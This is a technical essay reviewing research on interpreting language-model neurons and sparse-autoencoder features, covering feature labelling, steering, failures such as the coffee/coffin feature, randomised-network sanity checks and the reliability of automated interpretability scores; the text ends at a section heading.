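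Researchers have had mixed results with "hallucination neurons", whose activations predict that a model's answer is false. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers built on these neurons in new subject areas. It measured the probability that a classifier rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In five models, this probability was 0.22 lower on average in a new area than in the original one. In some pairs of areas it fell below 0.5, meaning that neurons linked to false answers in one area indicated correct answers in the other.

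*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) is more encouraging. In Gemma 3 4B, no neuron was selected on all three question sets, but classifiers built on one set still beat guessing on the others. The signal may be spread over many neurons, with different ones selected on each dataset. The classifier that scored highest on its own data (0.969) transferred worst, scoring 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two sets.

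van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, come closer to the original experiment. They had a language model label the same features using four corpora: the Pile, another collection of web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Of 258 features in a small Pythia model that were active in at least one corpus, only 190 were active in all four. How well the labels predicted activations also changed from corpus to corpus. But on some measures, drawing different examples from the same corpus changed the scores about as much, so part of this instability is noise. The labels for a given feature stayed similar in wording, unlike the three readings of neuron 221.

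The four corpora differ in topic, style and vocabulary, so it is hard to tell why a label fails. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, kept the meaning fixed and changed only the language or alphabet. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between them without loss. Karne took 300 sentences and selected features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose published labels described content. If a label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence.

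In the deepest layer tested, these features missed 7.3% of the reworded English sentences, 15.4% of the original Russian ones, 25.6% of the Serbian Latin ones and 34.6% of the Serbian Cyrillic ones. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on every version of a sentence about a leader called Hu except the Serbian Cyrillic one.

Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian, which makes the miss rates for those languages look better than they otherwise would. The selection didn't use Serbian text, so it can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets. That gap was almost absent in the earliest layer tested. These labels fail less badly than the ones for neuron 221 because they usually name something the feature responds to, but they don't show in which languages and alphabets it responds reliably.

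## Features read by people: Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Neuron 221 had a different theme in each corpus, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things even within a single corpus. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

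One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that features have to share neurons. Sharing does little harm if the features rarely occur together. A passage is rarely in Korean and Arabic at once, so one neuron can help represent both languages.

Bricken and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, found that neurons can also be mixed without superposition. They trained networks in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simple example shows why. A network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is on only in context A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the network always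 guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

They therefore stopped trying to train networks with readable neurons and instead used a sparse autoencoder to look for readable directions in the activations of an ordinary network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes the activations x of one layer and calculates how active each feature is:

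fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature i, b is a learned offset, and cᵢ sets how good the match must be before the feature becomes active. Negative results become zero, so most features can be inactive on any one input. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

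loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty is necessary because there are more features than neurons, so many combinations of features can rebuild the same activations. Suppose that x − b is (3, 4). Two features along the axes can rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it exactly with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If this combination is common, the autoencoder lowers its loss by giving it a feature of its own.

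The same pressure may produce features narrower than the model's own concepts. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. Bricken and colleagues think the model treats at least some of these contexts separately, but they acknowledge that the penalty could be responsible for others.

The loss has no term for meaning or for how the model uses its activations, so training does not guarantee that a feature will have a clear theme or an effect on the output that fits that theme.

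### Four claims about Arabic script

In their 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on 8 billion activations from a network with one layer of 512 neurons. They examined a few features in detail, and one seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own range of computer codes, so a program can recognise them without human judgment. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the program estimated how much more likely it was to appear in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole.

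The first claim was that the feature is specific, meaning that when it is active, the text is usually in Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

The second was sensitivity, meaning that the feature is usually active when the text is in Arabic script. Specificity doesn't guarantee this, since a feature could be active only on Arabic script and still miss nine Arabic words in ten. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score. Missing Arabic text and activating on other text both lower the correlation, so it doesn't show what share of Arabic text the feature catches. The feature certainly misses some, since in a sample of examples it was inactive on five occurrences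 of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". When the model splits a character into several tokens, the feature is typically active only on the last. Other features cover these cases, so the model's encoding of Arabic script is spread over several features.

The third claim was that the feature changes the model's output in the expected way. Bricken and colleagues calculated which next tokens the feature makes more likely, and found the largest increases for Arabic characters or parts of them. They then removed the feature by subtracting fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activations and running the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic text got worse, while its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts sometimes improved. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the list "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the resulting text matched the feature's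 label.

The fourth was that no single neuron matches the feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only in one of them. Since top examples can miss a lot, the researchers also looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's. That neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was a small part of what activated it.

They also trained a second network from a different random start and found a feature in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. The Arabic feature was therefore not an accident of one training run, although both networks learned from the same dataset.

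The program could also be wrong. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the correlation with the program's score was 0.8, and the feature was right in most of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues examined. For example, the program had rejected sequences with spaces. For base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, the correlation was only 0.38. They attribute this mainly to the program, which also counted other kinds of code that have a feature of their own. They may be right, but a low correlation is weak support for a label whatever the reason.

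"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that these features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Choosing them this way is reasonable when the claim is only that such features exist, and the Arabic results support that claim very well.

### Rating a random sample

To test the claim that features are usually readable, Adam Jermyn, one of the study's authors, rated a random set of features and neurons blind. The study avoided relying on the examples with the highest activations by dividing each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drawing examples from them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

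The scale went up to 14 and covered the rater's confidence in a reading, how well the active tokens and the effects on the output each fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. A language model's ratings were also higher for the features.

A gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is unlikely to come from chance or slight bias. The absolute scores are less reliable, because the only rater had helped write the scoring rules and nobody could check whether another person would have found the same patterns. In the BERT experiment, annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

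Sampling from equal intervals of activation improved on reading only the top examples, but the intervals do not contain equal numbers of tokens. A feature is usually weakly active far more often than strongly active, so the lowest of the 11 intervals may hold most of the tokens, yet it counts no more than the highest. The study found that strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

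### The feature that became a bridge

Seven months later, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Nearly all the top examples for one feature in the largest autoencoder mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

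A program can't recognise a reference to a bridge from character codes, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages that activated the feature. The rubric had four levels:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to text further away |
| 2 | Loosely related, or related to text nearby |
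| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the text |

Passages that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature were all highly consistent with its label. Weaker activations were less specific and included passages about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons. A weak activation may reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, or a looser connection with it. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these reasons apply.

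"Scaling Monosemanticity" left sensitivity largely unmeasured, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. These results suggest that the feature doesn't just respond to English words, but an encyclopedia article about the bridge is a very easy test of sensitivity.

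### Steering as a check on a label

The best-known result came from steering, an intervention that sets a feature to a chosen value v while the model is running:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

The later layers then continue from x′ instead of x. Templeton and colleagues made this substitution at every token. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

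Steering a feature provides evidence that reading examples can't. The researchers chose the label from texts that activate the feature, then turned the feature on for prompts where it is normally inactive, and the effect on the model's output still matched the label. If the label described only the feature's inputs, there would be no reason to expect this match.

Steering usually required setting the feature to values outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. At around 100 times its maximum on such text, the model typically produced nonsense. An answer obtained at ten times the maximum shows what the direction does when it is extremely strong, but not what the feature does at its usual levels. Artificial pictures that excite a unit far more than any photograph can have the same limitation.

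Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in code more rigorously. They first noticed it on a misspelled variable in Python, which suggested narrower labels such as "Python mistakes" or "typos", and they looked for counterexamples to each. The feature was also active on the same bug in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on a typo in an English sentence but active on division by zero, so it wasn't a typo detector. Steering the feature upward made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. They still don't claim that the feature covers all errors.

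Their comparison of steering methods is much weaker. They took seven cases in which steering with features had worked and tried steering with a direction calculated from one or a few example prompts instead, which worked in two. Because they had chosen the cases where features succeeded, the other method could at most have tied.

Templeton and colleagues also note that the four features they examined first, including the bridge, had straightforward meanings and weren't representative. The autoencoders missed many concepts that the model knew. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Training minimises error and a sparsity penalty, which are only stand-ins for what the researchers want, and they had no agreed measure of whether a set of features is right. They also warn that a feature for deception does not show that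 a model deceives anyone, since a model needs that concept to understand a story about a liar.

### Below the top of the range

Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomes these results, including the steered model known as Golden Gate Claude, but objects to naming features after their strongest examples. According to the ratings in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, when the bridge feature is active, text at its median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes little more than an extreme case.

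A made-up feature shows how much the answer depends on which examples people look at. Suppose that it is active on 10,000 tokens:

- On the top 1% (100 tokens), its average activation is 10, and all of them refer to the bridge.
- On the next 9% (900 tokens), the average is 4, and 60% refer to the bridge.
- On the remaining 90% (9,000 tokens), the average is 0.5, and 2% refer to the bridge.

In total, 820 tokens refer to the bridge. The feature's specificity can be almost any number:

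| Examples used | Share that refer to the bridge |
|---|---|
| The 20 with the highest activation | 100% |
| Equal numbers from the three groups | 54% |
| A random sample of all 10,000 | 8% |
| All 10,000, weighted by activation | 36% |

Someone who reads the top 20 examples would be certain of the label. Sampling equally from each level, as in the 2023 rating, reveals a problem but greatly understates it for a typical token. Aizi suggests that Anthropic state what fraction of a feature's activations fall in each interval, which would let readers calculate the third figure.

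One of Aizi's co-authors replied in the comments that the strength of an activation matters. Removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so it makes sense to weight each example by its activation, as in the last row. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't make the label accurate here, because weak activations are so numerous that they still make up half of the total. If their average were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the weighted share would rise from 36% to 58%, so the argument depends on measurements for each feature. Joseph Bloom made a related suggestion in a comment on Burget's *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), that features with low activations may contribute so little to the rebuilt activations that they don't matter in practice.

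Templeton and colleagues likewise argue that the largest activations have the most impact. This is plausible for any one feature, because a larger activation adds a longer vector to the sum, but it doesn't hold when comparing different features. On two prompts, they switched off each active feature in turn, and the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect on the answer was only 0.12. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for California was among the five that mattered most but only the 97th most active.

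The same commenter shared some of Aizi's concern. The model might use weak activations for a different computation, and "deception" could in principle consist of weak activations of several features with harmless labels. The commenter saw some evidence against this in the code-error experiment, where suppressing one feature was enough to make the model ignore a bug. However, that experiment pushed the feature far below zero, so it provides little evidence about what ordinary weak activations do.

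Aizi suggested treating a feature as active only above about half its maximum. Templeton and colleagues also note that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much error. In the made-up example, keeping only the top 1% makes the feature perfectly specific. It also discards 720 of the 820 tokens that refer to the bridge, so a monitor using the feature would miss 88% of the references it previously caught. Raising specificity in this way lowers sensitivity, which nobody had measured properly.

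### Coffee and coffins

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic keeps the model private. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) tried the same steps on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used ready-made autoencoders called Llama Scope, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

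The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it chose coffee when this feature was turned up. Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also responded to text and steered the model as their labels suggested.

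Ronge and colleagues checked specificity by writing sentences for each of the four rubric levels and measuring the coffee feature's activation, which rose with each level. This check is useful, but invented sentences can only reveal false alarms that the researcher has thought of. Anthropic's check worked in the opposite direction, starting from the text that activated a feature.

The coffins in the title come from a layer 29 feature that was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Steering supported this narrower reading. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature turned down it used words like "casket". Someone who steered only with prompts about drinks might well have confirmed the wrong label. Similarly, a feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "morsel"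 and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards responded to exposure in photography.

In these cases the features behaved consistently, and the labels were wrong. Other results are harder to blame on wording:

- Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, but only two of the five features were the most active one on their own list.
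- A feature labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It responded to what followed "cup of" or "drank", even if that was poison.
- A feature labelled as discussions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

The last one is the clearest example of Aizi's objection. A feature that is active on nearly every token can't be specific to climate change, whatever its strongest examples have in common.

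Steering also had erratic effects. The model normally named baseball as its favourite sport. Turning up a tennis feature by one step changed the answer to soccer, and only the second step produced tennis. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but tea at 6 and 8. The grammar also began to break down at those two higher strengths. Turning up a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength tested.

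Ronge and colleagues say that their examples aren't a representative sample. They looked for failures, so they can't show how common failures are. The Golden Gate Bridge example has the same limitation for successes. Their model and autoencoders were also far smaller than Anthropic's. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on features for safety, and that researchers should put more effort into testing what a feature does to the output.

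Those tests also need a null comparison. The switch from baseball to soccer may have had nothing to do with tennis, since any small disturbance could change the model's output from one common answer to another. Steering by the same amount along random directions would show how often that happens.

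## Automated feature labels tested against untrained networks

A person who spent five minutes on each of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 1,400 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, as OpenAI's o4-mini did for the coffee and coffin features. They also use a language model to score each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Developers can average this automated interpretability score over a random sample of features to compare autoencoders. But the average is evidence about what a network has learned only if it is lower for an untrained network.

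### How a label gets its score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure for single neurons in 2023. One language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a label. A second model, given only the label and some text, predicts the neuron's activation on each token, a step called simulation. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

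Take a feature that is active on the token "papers", with a label about written documents such as academic papers and court documents. The feature and label are real, but the sentence and numbers here are made up:

| | The | court | papers | were | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from the label (0 to 10) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.92. The label loses a little because it led the second model to expect some activity on "court".

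Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two scores that take less compute because they only need yes-or-no judgments. In detection, the scoring model is given whole passages and picks out those that contain a token on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model classifies whether the feature is active on them. For example, marking "papers" would be correct and marking "late" would be wrong.

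Researchers often summarise these judgments as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a random correct example above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. With five examples of each kind there are 25 pairs, so ranking 23 correctly gives an AUC of 0.92.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

The first well-known test of whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned came from research on images. A saliency map shades each pixel of a picture by how much that pixel matters to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for the chosen class and x is the picture. Many variants produce cleaner-looking maps. One multiplies the gradient by the picture, and another, guided backpropagation, sets negative values to zero while calculating the gradient.

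Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random values, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change greatly in this test. The plain gradient maps did change, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network was random.

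Multiplying the gradient by the picture gave a more misleading result. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, people could still make out the bird's shape after several blocks of the network had been scrambled. When the correlation between the old and new maps took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, it fell to zero almost at once, but people mostly notice the outline, which comes from the photograph. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero and only the digit can show up. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

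A second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels for pictures of digits. These networks were more than 95% accurate on the training pictures but no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a map is useless for explaining a network if it doesn't depend on the network. But they argue that the test's result depends on the task and the data. If an image contains only a digit, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. The map for a random network that passes on the structure of its input may highlight it too, so the two maps match because there is nothing else to highlight.

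They therefore designed tasks in which the right map differed from the obvious one. In one task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first counted towards the answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

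This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the network in at least some settings. It doesn't help someone who has only a map of a single bird, since that map would look much the same for an untrained network.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations at different layers of the ordinary models and of four altered versions:

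- The first used the model's original parameters from before training, which Pythia's developers had published.
- The second replaced all the trained parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.
- The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings of the tokens.
- The fourth, a control, kept the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that "papers" never entered the network as the same vector twice.

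Heap and colleagues sampled 100 random features from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write and score the labels. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised networks narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that features become more specific in larger autoencoders, which makes the scoring task easier.

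Trained and randomised networks also tended to score closer to each other than to the control on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The main patterns held when the researchers used ten times as much training text on two of the models and when they varied the number of features on another.

The "papers" feature in the example above has a fairly accurate label, even though it came from the largest Pythia model before any training. Even an untrained network gives each token a fixed vector, and its random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. A direction that picks out "papers" at the input can therefore have a counterpart several layers later.

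The algebra is simple for a single layer that only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose that the input is a sparse sum of directions plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the directions and z says how active each one is, with most entries zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Suppose an input is a sparse sum Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds their coefficients. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum with the same z and new directions WD, so the output has much the same structure for an autoencoder to find as the input. Real layers are more complicated. In experiments on artificial data and word vectors, passing the data through a small random network often seemed to make it easier to rebuild from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from structure that random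 networks preserve and how much from structure that the networks add.

### One token or many

Heap and colleagues published a few randomly chosen features from the largest model with their top examples. Each of the nine features from the randomised networks was active on a single token in its examples, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". Some of the labels were still poor. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

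To measure this difference, they calculated how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

If all the activation falls on "papers", H is 0. If it is spread equally over eight tokens, H is 3.

Unlike the interpretability scores, entropy distinguished the trained models from the randomised ones. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers encode more abstract properties, but was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way.

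High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the control had consistently high entropy and its features made no sense. Only the trained network had a group of features that were both active on many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activity well. In the randomised networks, labels tended to predict activity less well the more tokens a feature responded to. Averaging the scores of the easy one-token features with those of the more interesting ones can hide this difference.

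Two earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran their autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but could make little sense of the others. The trained model's features scored clearly higher for interpretability. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

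Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the data. In text, a specific concept such as "serendipitous" is rare, and its rarity is related to its meaning, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A random network that preserves the sparse structure of its input would then produce readable features from text but few from chess. This would be another case in which the test's result depends on the data, as Yona and Greenfeld found for images.

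### What defenders of autoencoders replied

Some people compared the news to a study that used a dead salmon to cast doubt on much brain-scanning research. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters thought the comparison went too far. One blamed the evaluation method and would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse. Another pointed out that one-token features are the easiest to score, since the scoring model only has to look for the token. This commenter had also found a feature that tracks a token's position in the text, and did not expect an untrained network to have one.

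The token entropy results support the point about one-token features. Heap and colleagues also say that autoencoders may capture more from trained networks than from random ones, so the two sides disagree less than the comparison with the salmon suggests. Both accept that a high average score is weak evidence that a network has learned the features. One commenter was not surprised that autoencoders find features of the data rather than of the model, but that finding is a more serious concern for anyone who wants to use them to study a model.

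### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They began with artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. To match the data, the autoencoders had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

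They measured how well an autoencoder rebuilt the data by explained variance:

EV = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

This score is 1 when the autoencoder rebuilds its input perfectly and 0 when it always returns the mean. Recovery is measured for each true direction as the largest cosine between it and any learned direction.

When all the true directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to find the true directions, but the other three designs learned different ones that reconstructed the data fairly well.

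In a more realistic version, some directions were active once in 16 data points and others about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The rarest directions contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so it isn't surprising that these three designs missed them. But the explained variance alone would not have shown a developer that they had missed over 90% of the directions.

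Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines whose training was restricted. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions. The second had a trainable decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights, and only its thresholds and decoder were trained.

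They trained all of these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. To measure interpretability, they sampled 200 features from each autoencoder and had GPT-4o-mini label each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the label to judge whether each of 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, did so. The paper's main scores are 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

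Two further tests looked at how useful the features are. Probing takes the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies them. Editing swaps some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

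| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract summarises these results as baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoder on both. The 0.69 is from the autoencoder with the fixed decoder, and the 0.73 is from the one whose decoder could move a little. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on both tests. Across all layers and designs in the main comparison, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

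The baseline that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature that reaches 0.6 with something meaningful has learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true direction has almost no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a random start, but this does not rule out partial matches. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637.

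The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a random decoder with a trained encoder is a weak null comparison. The random encoder is a better comparison, and it scored much lower, with only about 30% of its features above 0.7. That is still a surprising number of readable features, including one with a label about words for kindness and positive traits. But the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so the score does reflect something the encoder learned.

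Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test separately.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports reporting the gap between trained and random autoencoders instead of the trained score alone. It tested an autoencoder with random features, adjusted so that about as many features were active at once as in a trained one. The random autoencoder did much worse than the trained one on all six tests in a standard set, but it scored 0.744 on one probing test. A reader who took 0.5 as the floor would have thought it weak but meaningful.

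Another easy null comparison is to swap the labels. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored features on passages that a language model had written to fit their labels, and then on passages written for another feature's label. With the wrong passages, accuracy fell to 2–4% for autoencoder features but stayed at 36–66% for neurons and random directions, because these are active on almost any text.

A language model with known units would give a more realistic test than artificial data. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer and only 8 active at once. These neurons scored 0.866 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The score can therefore distinguish networks whose neurons differ greatly in readability. An autoencoder trained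 on one layer's output recovered the neurons' directions with an average cosine of 0.465, while random directions would reach a little over 0.2. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

### Checking the score itself

Even for a trained network, a score may not show that a label is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives each label's specificity and sensitivity (the two qualities tested for the Arabic feature) and its IoU (the overlap measure from Network Dissection).

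| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specificity alone can't tell "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity alone can't tell it from "dog". Only IoU singles out the right label.

The paper uses two checks, inspired by those of Adebayo and colleagues. Both start with a correct label and the list of inputs that fit it. The missing-labels check removes a random half of the list, and the extra-labels check doubles the list by adding random inputs. A sound score should fall in both checks. The paper tests 18 scores on units from vision and language models. To pass a check, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the units, both in these experiments and for idealised neurons. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks.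 Accuracy failed both, and AUC failed the extra-labels check, falling for only 59% of the real units.

AUC and accuracy fail mainly because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus an equal number of inactive ones. IoU drops to 0.5. But if a researcher tests the label on 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, there is about a 95% chance that none of the inactive passages fits the label, and the label gets a perfect score. Heap and colleagues used AUC, and Korznikov and colleagues used accuracy on a half-and-half sample, so both studies may have scored vague labels too highly. Correlation has the same weakness when half of the sample comes from the strongest activations, as in several well-known studies.

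Even with a better score, researchers would still need an untrained network for comparison. A label such as "the token 'papers'" would do very well on all five scores that passed, whether or not the network was trained.

### Limiting false discoveries

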